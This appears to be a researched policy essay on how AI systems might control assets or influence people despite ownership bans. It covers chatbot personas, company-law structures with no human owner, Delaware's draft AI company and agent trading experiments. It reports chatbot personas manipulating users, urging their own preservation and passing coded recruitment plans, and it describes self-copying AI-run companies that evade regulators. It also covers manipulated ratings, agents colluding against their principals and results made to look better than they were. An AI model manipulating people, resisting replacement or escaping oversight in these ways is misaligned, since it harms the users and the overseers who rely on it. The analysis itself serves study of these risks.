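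A typical user first posted an introduction to the persona, then a long statement that the chatbot had written. The user's earlier interests then faded from the account, and the chatbot wrote more and more of the posts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update that Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that users went on to start a project with the persona in about 30 per cent of cases.

Users helped the personas spread or survive in several ways. Some posted seed prompts, short texts that bring out a similar persona when someone else pastes them into a chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others, often at the chatbot's suggestion, saved a description of their persona so they could recreate it on another company's model. Some set up websites and discussion groups or argued for AI rights, including rights to memory and continued existence.

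In one case, two chatbots exchanged messages in a simple code. Their users passed the messages back and forth, probably without reading them. Lopez decoded the messages and found a plan for recruiting people. It called for three posts a day on X and one on Reddit, and each recruit would start by pasting a prompt into several AI systems and reporting what happened. The plan shows that a chatbot can write recruitment instructions, but not that anybody followed them.

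Lopez found the cases by manually searching hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people who fitted the pattern. This method cannot show how common the pattern is, because it leaves out everyone who used the same chatbot without posting about it. Lopez estimates that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users. If 1,000 of the accounts were real cases, that would be one for every 190,000 daily users, but the true number could be much higher or lower. Lopez names drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as apparent predictors, but had no comparison group of other Reddit users, so the sample cannot establish who is most at risk.

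It is also unclear how much the personas caused. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one reader objected that users who believe they are helping a conscious being are misguided altruists, not victims of a parasite. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite when its host is willing. (A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, takes the biological comparison further.) Either way, these users have the kind of sincere belief that makes it possible to keep a nominee for little money.

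According to another comment, a seed prompt may carry little information and only trigger a state that the model could already enter. If so, changing the prompt would make little difference to the persona, and selection among prompts could do little to make these personas evolve. The persona would depend mainly on the model, which the developer controls.

The effect of replacing the model somewhat supports this view. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting such material, although the company brought the model back within days after users campaigned for it. Some of those users would probably have lost interest anyway. Others recovered when they caught the chatbot in an obvious lie, and one recovered after a newer model from another company challenged the first chatbot's claims. Control over these users was therefore often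 fragile. The half who carried on had stayed involved for months, longer than any of the persuasion experiments followed a continuing relationship.

### Commercial pressure towards the same traits

Training favoured models that won approval, and the people who chose them wanted sales, votes, attention or successful arguments. None of this selection depended on an asset ban. The studies did not compare AI systems that could own assets with ones that could not, so they cannot show how much a ban would add to this selection. A direct test could train agents in two versions of the same market, one where they could keep and spend their earnings and one where only their operators could. It would then measure how much effort each group put into influencing people.

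Companies already have commercial reasons to release models that people enjoy using. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 set off the spread of Spiral Personas, because the boom began within days. The updated model was also the most persuasive version in the 2025 study of political persuasion. It scored 3.5 points higher on persuasion than a version from the previous August, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The timing suggests a link between persuasiveness and the personas, but the researchers had told the model to argue about politics, whereas the personas mostly appeared without such instructions.

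A further update in April 2025 became notorious for flattering users. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written partly with AI, users who tested this version came back more often, and OpenAI released it despite a warning from its safety team. If that account is right, the company's measure of success favoured a trait that its safety staff wanted to remove.

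Developers can also select against persuasive models, but so far they have done so unevenly. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

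## How company law can let AI control assets without a nominee

An AI system that controls a company may not need a nominee, because the company can hold the assets. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue anyone who takes its money. An asset ban stops an AI system from holding title, but here the company holds title, and whoever decides what the company does controls its assets.

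In an ordinary company, people make those decisions. Owners choose the managers, and either group can switch off any software the company uses. An AI system could have lasting control only if the company carried on without owners, or with owners who could not interfere.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already allows this. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. Members can arrange the management of an LLC almost as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

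1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that run the software and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The result is a memberless LLC. Its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's output, so if the software orders a server, the company has ordered it. The software does not have to be intelligent, and one of Bayern's examples is a simple broker of cloud computing. But its output must be provable in court. The company would also need a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses it. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

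The fourth step is the most doubtful, because a company with no members must normally wind up. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this requirement is often only a default. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, and Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change or remove this limit. New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". On his reading, a founder could set the period at a thousand years.

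Ohio's House Bill 469 might not prevent this. Its attribution clause gives the assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for the system, but after the third step that person could be the company. The bill's ban on AI managers is a bigger obstacle, since a court could decide that the operating agreement in effect appoints the AI as manager. However, the founder could form the company in another state. US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so Bayern needs only one state to accept his method.

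### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also describes a variant in which neither company ever lacks a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. A admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, and no human owns any part of either.

Corporate law has a rule for a similar arrangement, in which a subsidiary holds shares in its parent. Delaware and other states do not count the subsidiary's votes, because the parent's directors could use them to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no equivalent. Bayern adds that such a rule would make little difference, because the software can go on running both LLCs without either of them voting.

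Another option is to keep human members but make it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, and 20 have been paid extra to vote no every time. He thinks four people who support the project would probably be enough, if all four had to consent to any interference with the software.

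Requiring members to act unanimously protects the assets far better than relying on a nominee's loyalty. Suppose that each of four people has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to take the money. If each held a quarter of it as a nominee, the chance of losing at least some would be about 19 per cent. If they were members who could act only unanimously, the chance that all four would want to take it would be about 1 in 160,000. In practice their decisions would not be independent, since one could offer to share the money with the rest, but a single loyal member could still block the theft. If a founder stayed on as the only member, the assets would be no safer than with a nominee, because he could normally rewrite the operating agreement and keep everything.

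### Objections from courts and banks

Matthew Scherer, a critic of Bayern, argues that courts would not accept an LLC without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he concludes that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute allows for 180 days without members. If a company remains an LLC during that time, the definition does not end it when its last member leaves. Virginia's statute even covers companies that start without members.

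Bayern's reading of the definition is more convincing, but a judge could accept it and still reject his conclusion. The grace periods probably exist so that a company whose only owner has died can find a new one, and a judge might refuse to let a founder extend one indefinitely. German lawyers have debated memberless companies since 1915. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, reports that most now think a German limited company can lose its last member, for example by inheriting its owner's shares, but can exist without one only for a transitional period before it dissolves. The pair of companies that own each other avoids this problem, so it is probably the safer design.

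Bayern also doubts that the question would often reach a judge. Operating agreements are private, so a woman who sells her house to a company run by software would have no reason to ask who runs it. If she found out later, she could hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money. Someone who wanted to hide the arrangement could also rewrite the company's papers during a dispute, or invent a member.

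This reply works better for house sales than for bank accounts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the finance industry's Know Your Customer rules tie transactions to identifiable persons to detect money laundering and fraud. A company that could not name anyone might be unable to open an account, and one that invented a member would be lying to its bank. The company could pay a real person to sign for the account, but that person could usually empty it, so the AI would again depend on someone's loyalty. Holding cryptocurrency would avoid the bank, but the company could then buy only from suppliers that accept it.

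Registration requirements are easier to meet. A US company generally has to keep a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Commercial agents do this for many companies at once and never hold their assets. They work for a fee and don't need to be persuaded, so an AI system could rely on them without being good with people.

### Competition for registrations

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works but considers it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime and other antisocial business. Bayern quotes his warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises behind the method.

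LoPucki also argues that such companies would be almost impossible to stop, because governments compete for company registrations. A company can avoid one state's rules by moving its registration to another state or country, often without moving its business. A state that required human controllers would therefore lose fees and might not stop any of these companies. US states also know little about who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones were breaking the rule.

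The incentive is strong in Delaware. Taxes and fees from the more than 2 million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI programme. In June Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a meeting that a new type of company for AI would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

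Other countries are competing too. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the Marshall Islands already permits decentralised autonomous organisations, which operate through blockchain software, and that in June Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation.

But a company needs more than registration to do business. Arbel and colleagues reply to LoPucki that governments could set conditions on things the company cannot easily do without, such as access to US markets and computing power. A company registered in the Marshall Islands would still need computing power, for example. Congress could also override permissive state laws. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger against a ban that one state enforces through its own company register than against one that the federal government enforces through banks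 and cloud providers.

### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal is much stricter than its existing LLC law, despite the fees at stake. According to Delaware News, the state's press service, a resolution required the Delaware AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage day to day.

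AICs would exist only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee headed by the secretary of state would choose the participants, and each would have up to 24 months to complete its test. Participants would have to swear that they could shut down the agent. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to tell them that the test was temporary and that the state did not endorse it. Officials could suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve.

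The agent would gain much of what ownership offers. The company could hold property, and the agent could spend its money on anything within the company's stated purpose, including computing power. But every AIC would have a single member, who could change the agent or dissolve the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the company could sue at the agent's direction. In the draft, however, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, so the agent could not have the company sue a dishonest customer if the member refused.

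Neither of Bayern's designs would work inside an AIC, because an AIC would have to dissolve once it had no member, whatever its operating agreement said, and one AIC could not be the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC could be the member, and only organisations, not individuals, could apply to the sandbox. If Bayern is right about LLCs, the member could be one of two LLCs that owned each other, leaving no human owner above the AIC. The draft does not expressly require a human owner anywhere in the chain, though it does require a human contact, and the committee could reject such an application.

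The member would have to put in cash at the start and add more whenever the company's funds fell below a minimum set by the secretary of state. In return, a member who kept the company adequately funded would generally not be liable for what the agent did. The exceptions would be fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the member should have known was outside the stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this protection is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

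Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November 2026 that no legislator had introduced the bill. Spotlight Delaware expected its introduction in 2027. On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, had written to Governor Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer warned of possible federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives, and that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

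Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibition would fail, and that without a legal way to operate in the United States, AI commerce would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. They have an interest in the outcome, since Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Their argument also raises a problem for their own proposal, because a founder who wanted to free an AI system from supervision would have no reason to apply for an AIC while Bayern's methods remained available. The AIC would mainly attract firms willing to accept supervision in exchange for protection from liability.

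### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want to use companies to make AI systems accountable. They describe an imaginary household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult and hire other companies' agents, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which system was responsible or how many there were.

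Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. The company could act only through a secure digital certificate, so no contract or asset sale made without it would count as the company's. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could then grant narrower permissions to others. Investigators could trace anything done with the certificate to the human owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

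The paper also predicts that A-corps would sort AI systems into stable units that the law can deter. This relies on its "resource constraint thesis", which holds that AI agents need resources, especially computing power, to achieve their goals, whatever those are. A managing AI would therefore share access to the company's money only with systems that had the same goals, because others might spend it on something else. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close, so the surviving A-corps would tend to be those whose AI systems worked towards consistent goals. A fine would set back those goals, so the company would have a reason to obey the law even if none of its AI systems cared about the law for its own sake.

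Safety researchers usually treat an AI's tendency to seek resources as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues see it as a means of control. If they are right, an asset ban has a further drawback, because courts cannot fine a system that owns nothing. Courts could still fine the people around it, but Arbel and colleagues argue that those people will often be unable to foresee or prevent what the system does.

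This selection would favour consistent goals, though, and not necessarily good ones. An A-corp with harmful goals would also survive if it stayed within the law or avoided getting caught. A fine also cannot take more than the company has. Suppose an offence would earn an A-corp $1 million, which it would keep even if caught, and the authorities would catch it one time in five. A fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the offence unprofitable, and an A-corp with $2 million could not pay it. A company planning such an offence would therefore have reason to keep its assets elsewhere.

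### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who also oppose legal personhood for AI, warn that companies run by software could do this on a large scale. Their paper, as Markovic describes it, calls these companies machine corporations, or M-corps. In one scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

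Humans have long used shell companies in the same way, but the managers of a human-run company may go to prison, while an M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst. Dissolution would do little to stop the software if copies of it were already running the sister companies. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, because the evidence could lie in millions or billions of documents that record an AI system's reasoning. The bans on AI personhood would not help much, since an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software.

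A company is harder to copy than software, which can be copied for almost nothing. Each new company needs a filing, a fee, a registered agent and, for most kinds of business, a bank account. Under Delaware's draft, each AIC would also need the committee's approval and its own minimum capital, and would owe $1,000 a year in tax. AICs would therefore be poorly suited to mass copying, while ordinary LLCs and lightly regulated offshore companies would suit it much better.

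If a family of companies managed to copy itself, it would meet Hendrycks's three conditions for selection. The companies could differ in their software and operating agreements, new ones would inherit both, and those best at keeping their money out of regulators' reach could pay for the most copies. Self-copying companies would therefore restore AI systems' ability to pay for their own copies, which an asset ban takes away.

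Hoel and Aguirre would let a company register or do business only if an identifiable person really controls it and answers for its actions. They suggest that stricter international standards on money laundering could cut companies without such a person off from banks. They say they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Their rule would thus create demand for the same kind of person an AI system would otherwise recruit as a nominee.

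Since January 2026, California has instead barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm on its own. This gives victims someone to sue even when the company at fault is an empty shell, provided they can find out whose system it was.

### How access to companies affects recruitment

The more easily an AI system can control assets through a company, the less an asset ban pushes it towards working through people. In the earlier example, where a system divides its effort between owning assets and recruiting people, the ban cut the productivity of owning from 1 to 0.2. If the system could use a company, and legal fees and cautious banks cut that productivity only to 0.8, it would have less reason to shift its effort to recruiting.

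| | Ownership allowed (A = 1) | Ban, company available (A = 0.8) | Ban, no company available (A = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on recruiting | 20% | 28% | 86% |
| Gain from assets it owns or controls | 0.894 | 0.678 | 0.074 |
| Gain through people | 0.224 | 0.265 | 0.464 |
| Total gain | 1.118 | 0.943 | 0.539 |

If the system can use a company, the ban barely changes how it divides its effort and does little to make it poorer. A legislature that then closed the company route would cut the system's total gain by 43 per cent and raise its gain through people by 75 per cent. Ohio's ban on AI managers and Hoel and Aguirre's rule would both have effects of this kind, making an asset ban more effective at limiting wealth and, for the same reason, increasing the pressure on the system to recruit people.

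Even a memberless LLC needs a founder, so an AI using a company also benefits from some skill with people. A founder may be easier to recruit than a nominee, because a founder has to cooperate only until the company is running, while a nominee must stay loyal for years. However, giving a company its own software and money is a far bigger favour than any that AI systems obtained in the persuasion experiments.

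The AI managers of AICs and A-corps would have different incentives because, although they would control assets without a nominee, each would answer to an owner. In an AIC, the owner could replace the manager or close the company at any time. The manager would therefore have little reason to recruit strangers. It would gain a great deal by keeping the owner satisfied, whether by earning good profits or by making the results look better than they were.

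## Compute credits, reputation and barter as substitutes for money

An AI system without money, a nominee or a company could still trade with people or other AI systems by using compute credits (prepaid or granted rights to use computing power), relying on its reputation, or swapping services, data and access directly. People accept money in exchange for other things, it keeps its value until they spend it, and it gives them a common unit for prices, but none of these substitutes does all three well.

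| Substitute | Means of exchange | Store of value | Unit of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute credits | Poor, because issuers forbid transfers | Poor, because credits expire, usually after a year | Good, because they have a listed price |
| Reputation | Indirect, because it attracts work and gifts but its holder cannot hand it over | Fair, while the platform and the account last | None |
| Barter | Works only if each side wants what the other offers | Poor for services, better for data | None |

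### Cigarettes in a prison camp

Money can arise without banks or a government. Radford's *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945) describes how this happened in the Italian and German camps where he was a prisoner during the Second World War. The camps normally held 1,200 to 2,500 men, who received roughly equal Red Cross parcels of food and cigarettes and swapped what they did not want. Within about a month they were quoting prices in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted cigarettes to spend later. German marks were available, but the prisoners used them only for gambling debts because the canteen sold so little.

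Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and a convenient size for small purchases. Everyone was willing to accept them because they were worth having for their own sake, but the men also smoked them, which caused most of the camp's economic troubles. Whenever deliveries stopped, stocks ran out, prices fell and more of the trade went back to barter. When several hundred thousand cigarettes arrived within a fortnight, prices soared.

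In 1944 the camp's shop and restaurant introduced a paper currency, the Bully Mark. Each note was worth one cigarette at first, and food in the shop backed every note in full. Then supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved, and the restaurant could no longer buy enough of the food that people wanted. The notes fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then lower, until only the restaurant would take them. Holders eventually got full value, but in prunes or cups of coffee. Radford considered the currency sound, but it failed because it could buy only what one issuer had in stock.

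The camp is an imperfect guide to AI. Cigarettes replaced the official money there because it bought almost nothing. Dollars, however, buy nearly everything an AI system could use, and most agents work for somebody who has them. A separate currency would be most useful to agents with no owner willing to pay for them, and there are probably few of those today.

### Compute credits

Like the prisoners' cigarettes, computing power is useful in itself and gets used up. It matters even more to an AI system than cigarettes did to the prisoners, because the system needs it to run and copy itself.

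Existing credits, however, are more like the Bully Mark. Model developers and cloud providers issue them on terms that rule out most uses of money. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) prohibit customers from selling, giving away or trading credits, and OpenAI may cancel the credits and close the account of anyone who tries. Unused credits normally expire after a year. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) also forbid transfers and set a one-year limit, and customers who close their accounts lose the balance. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, lets an organisation share promotional credits among its own accounts but not sell them, and can cancel them at any time.

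Expiry limits how much a system can save. Suppose a system receives 100 credits a month and spends 60. If credits last a year, its balance can never exceed 1,200. With the same income and spending, a bank balance would pass 1,200 after 30 months and keep growing.

A credit also buys only what its issuer sells. OpenAI's credits pay for OpenAI's services, so an agent built on a rival's model could not use them to run more copies of itself. Cloud credits are more flexible, because a cloud customer can rent servers and run its own software on them. But AWS does not let customers spend promotional credits on mining cryptocurrency, which would turn computing power into money, or on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for hiring people to do small online tasks. An agent would therefore find it hard to turn these credits into cash or human help.

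An agent could still get round the restrictions by spending its credits on a job for someone else in return for a favour, since no credits would be transferred. Companies already do something similar when they build a product on a developer's model and charge their own customers for it. Supporters can also help by buying credits. OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT* explains that eligible customers can buy new credits for another person's account but cannot give away credits they already have. An AI system that relied on such gifts would need to be good with people, just as it would to find a nominee, but each supporter would have to do much less than a nominee would.

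Exchanges are trying to make computing power easier to trade. CME Group, a major US futures exchange operator, has announced contracts that each represent a month's rent of an Nvidia H100 or B200 chip. One of its executives called computing power "the currency of the AI age". CME had hoped to launch the contracts in early October 2026 but could not get approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC's review of two rental contracts ran until 9 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comments (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Kalshi, a prediction market, was already selling a similar product by August (Bautzer,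 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

The executive's phrase is marketing, because the contracts would follow an index of rental prices. They would protect a buyer against a rise in the cost of computing power but would not supply any. An AI system would still need a person or company with an account to trade them. The contracts could, however, give computing power a standard public price, which would make it a better unit of account.

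### Reputation on agent marketplaces

A good reputation brings in work, customers and sometimes gifts, such as the tokens that admirers sent to Truth Terminal. A creditor cannot seize it, and relying on it does not use it up. But a seller's ratings are usually worth little on another platform, and the platform that displays them can delete them or close the account.

AI agents can already build reputations of their own. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) write in *Diagon* that platforms for AI agents are adding reputation systems and markets for skills, and cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, as an example of large numbers of agents interacting. To study such markets, they simulated one in which 25 agents, running on five different models, hired one another for jobs such as data analysis and document editing. A buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price and decided after seeing the work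 whether to pay the rest. All the agents could see how fully others had paid in the past. Every six rounds, the researchers removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. They ran the market ten times, for 24 rounds each.

Agents that paid more of what they had promised tended to end up richer. Liu and colleagues call the correlation of 0.438 strong, but it means that payment history accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in wealth. It also does not show that paying fairly made agents richer, because a more capable model might be better at both judging work and earning money. Buyers still underpaid for 14 per cent of the work that met the required standard, and telling agents to be honest did not consistently help. The agents used money throughout, so the experiment tested whether reputation can support money, not whether it can replace it.

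In another version, agents could see which model family they were dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, and quality and wealth did not improve as expected. If real agents behaved the same way, copies of a widely used model would have many willing trading partners, whether or not they did good work. This favouritism would shut out competitors much as collusion does, even without any agreement between the agents.

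An AI system can also manipulate ratings, because it can run many accounts. If a seller with 20 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars adds 30 five-star ratings from accounts it controls, its average rises to 4.4. A platform can make this harder by counting only ratings from paid jobs. If each fake job is priced at $20 and the platform takes a 10 per cent fee, the 30 ratings cost the seller $60, because it gets the rest back. A system with no access to money could not pay for the fake jobs, so an asset ban might make some ratings more trustworthy. But an operator who gained from the ratings could easily pay for them.

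Even an honest rating is useful only if buyers consult it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses, found that the customers' agents favoured the first proposal they received. In a market like this, businesses would gain more from responding quickly than from having a record of good work.

### Barter between agents

Barter needs no currency, but each side must have what the other wants. Suppose that each of n agents has one good and wants one of the others' goods, chosen at random. The chance that a given pair want each other's goods is 1/(n − 1)², and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that can swap directly is therefore

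n / (2(n − 1))

With 12 agents, an average of about 0.55 pairs can swap directly, so more often than not nobody can make a direct swap. Adding agents does not help, because the average stays close to one half. Most agents have to arrange a chain of trades through others.

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent in their simulation started with one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but in groups of 8 to 12, agents succeeded less than half the time. A central planner improved the results only slightly. When the agents could issue IOUs, they never began using them as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why they should. When Rohit and Imas added an exchange with money, every agent got the good it wanted.

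The prisoners quickly invented money and the agents failed to, but the prisoners had an advantage. Nearly everyone in the camp either wanted cigarettes or knew plenty of people who did. In the simulation, each agent wanted a single good, so no good was as widely wanted as cigarettes. Real agents all need computing power, so a simulation that let agents trade it freely would be a fairer test of whether they can create a currency.

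General-purpose AI systems may also find barter easier than people do, because one model can translate a contract, write code or analyse sales figures, depending on what its partner wants. But a partner that runs on an equally capable model could do the work itself. The best things to barter are therefore those that other agents cannot produce, such as private data, spare computing power, or access to a database or a company's internal systems. Many of these belong to the people or companies the agents act for, who may not have agreed to the trade.

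An AI agent most often barters with its operator, who pays for the computers the agent runs on in return for useful work. Neither has to search for someone to trade with, because the operator chose the agent for that work.

### Trading with real goods and virtual money

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic gave each employee a budget of $100, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated for a week on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a folding bicycle. The employees owned all the goods and money, so the arrangement would be lawful under an asset ban.

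Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each agent had a 50% chance of running on a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated deals by both models almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got from the weaker one. The stronger model got better prices through bargaining skill, which helped the person it represented at the expense of the person on the other side.

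One agent acquired something for itself after the employee it worked for said it could spend up to $5 on a present for Claude. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. This makes Anthropic a sort of nominee, though it has little reason to steal the balls.

Agents can also compete for the chance to run. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard system in which groups of 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. Agents that helped complete the task earned more money. Those that repeatedly failed to help lost it, and the system could remove them. On a set of maths problems, a group's accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent to 57 per cent after practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts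 of the market, such as the auction.

The virtual money had no value outside the experiment, but during the experiment it determined which agents acted and which remained. A company could run its own agents this way without giving them any property. Under an asset ban, earnings would then still determine which agents remained, and the company would decide what counted as useful.

### Whether Ohio's bill would cover these substitutes

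Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning or controlling digital assets, which might include compute credits. Under OpenAI's terms, credits do not "confer upon you any personal property right", but a court could still count them as assets. That would make little difference in most cases, because the credits are already in the account of a person or company that could still let an agent spend them.

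The bill is harder to apply to reputation. A court might treat an account or username as a digital asset, but it could hardly transfer other people's good opinion of the agent that used it. The bill is also hard to apply to bartered services, because once an agent has translated a document in exchange for some analysis, there may be nothing left to own. A dataset received in a swap, however, would probably belong to the responsible person.

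Issuers and platforms have much more practical power over these substitutes than a state would. OpenAI can cancel a balance or close an account itself, but Ohio would first have to learn of a trade and then persuade a court that the bill applied.

### What each substitute rewards

Compute credits favour systems that please whoever grants them. Because credits expire, they also favour spending soon over saving, which should limit how much power any one system can build up. The worst case is a system that uses its credits to run more copies of itself, since the copies can keep running past the credits' expiry date if someone keeps paying for them.

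Reputation favours honest dealing when buyers can check the work and platforms can detect fake accounts, and favours manipulating ratings when they cannot. In the *Diagon* market, buyers were good at recognising excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored between zero and half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Sellers of such work would gain more from looking competent than from improving it a little.

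Barter favours agents that find reliable partners and treat them well. Agents in the *Diagon* market bought from their own customers far more often than the roughly 8 per cent expected by chance. Lasting partnerships can discourage cheating, but they could also help agents act together against their principals, for example by exchanging confidential data. A bank payment leaves a record with an outside institution, whereas a swap between agents may appear only in their messages, if their operators keep them.

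The substitutes could also reduce the pressure to recruit people. In the earlier example of a system dividing its effort under a ban, owning assets had a productivity of 0.2 and recruiting 0.5. Suppose the system can also trade in substitutes, with a productivity of 0.3. The share of its effort spent on recruiting falls from 86 per cent to 66 per cent, and its gain through people falls from 0.464 to 0.406. Its total gain rises from 0.539 to 0.616, so the ban becomes less effective at keeping AI systems poor but does less to favour recruitment. The pressure to recruit falls only if the system can earn the substitutes without winning people over. What it earns by working for other agents may qualify, but gifts of credits and a large following do not.

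## What dependence on people does to an AI system's harmfulness

An AI system that depends on people loses something if it ruins them, but it may also gain by getting more out of them while it can. A parasite is in a similar position with its host. Biologists call the harm it does virulence, and the term can be extended to the harm an AI system does to the people it depends on. If an asset ban makes AI systems more dependent on people, the theory of virulence may help predict whether those people will fare better or worse.

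### The trade-off theory of virulence

In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that the harm a parasite does to its host can be a by-product of its success in spreading. A virus that multiplies faster inside its host does more damage, but it is also more likely to reach another host. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* describes the conventional wisdom until the 1980s, which was that parasites would become harmless because a parasite that kills its host loses the place where it lives.

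Anderson and May measured a parasite's success by the number of new hosts that each infected host goes on to infect. For a given supply of uninfected hosts, this number is proportional to

β(α) / (μ + α + γ)

Here α is the rate at which the parasite kills its hosts, which is the usual mathematical measure of virulence. Hosts die of other causes at rate μ and recover at rate γ. Infections end at the sum of these three rates, so a larger sum means shorter infections. The transmission rate, β, depends on α because faster parasite growth inside the host raises both.

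Without that link the theory would be trivial. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* points out that if transmission and harm could evolve separately, a virus could evolve to spread faster and kill less. The outcome also depends on how transmission rises with harm. If it rose in direct proportion, selection would push virulence as high as it could go. If it rises more and more slowly as harm increases, some intermediate level of virulence does best.

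Suppose that β = b√α, where b is a constant, so that doubling the transmission rate takes four times the harm. The expression above is then largest when

α = μ + γ

Selection favours a rate of harm equal to the rate at which the parasite would lose its hosts anyway. A parasite loses little by killing a host that would soon die or recover.

### When nominees drop out sooner

In the comparison with AI, the hosts are people who hold assets for a system or act for it. Transmission is the rate at which the system gains more people through them. α is the rate at which people drop out because of how the system uses them, for instance because it bankrupts or exhausts them. γ is the rate at which people change their minds and leave, and μ is the rate at which they leave for unrelated reasons, including arrest.

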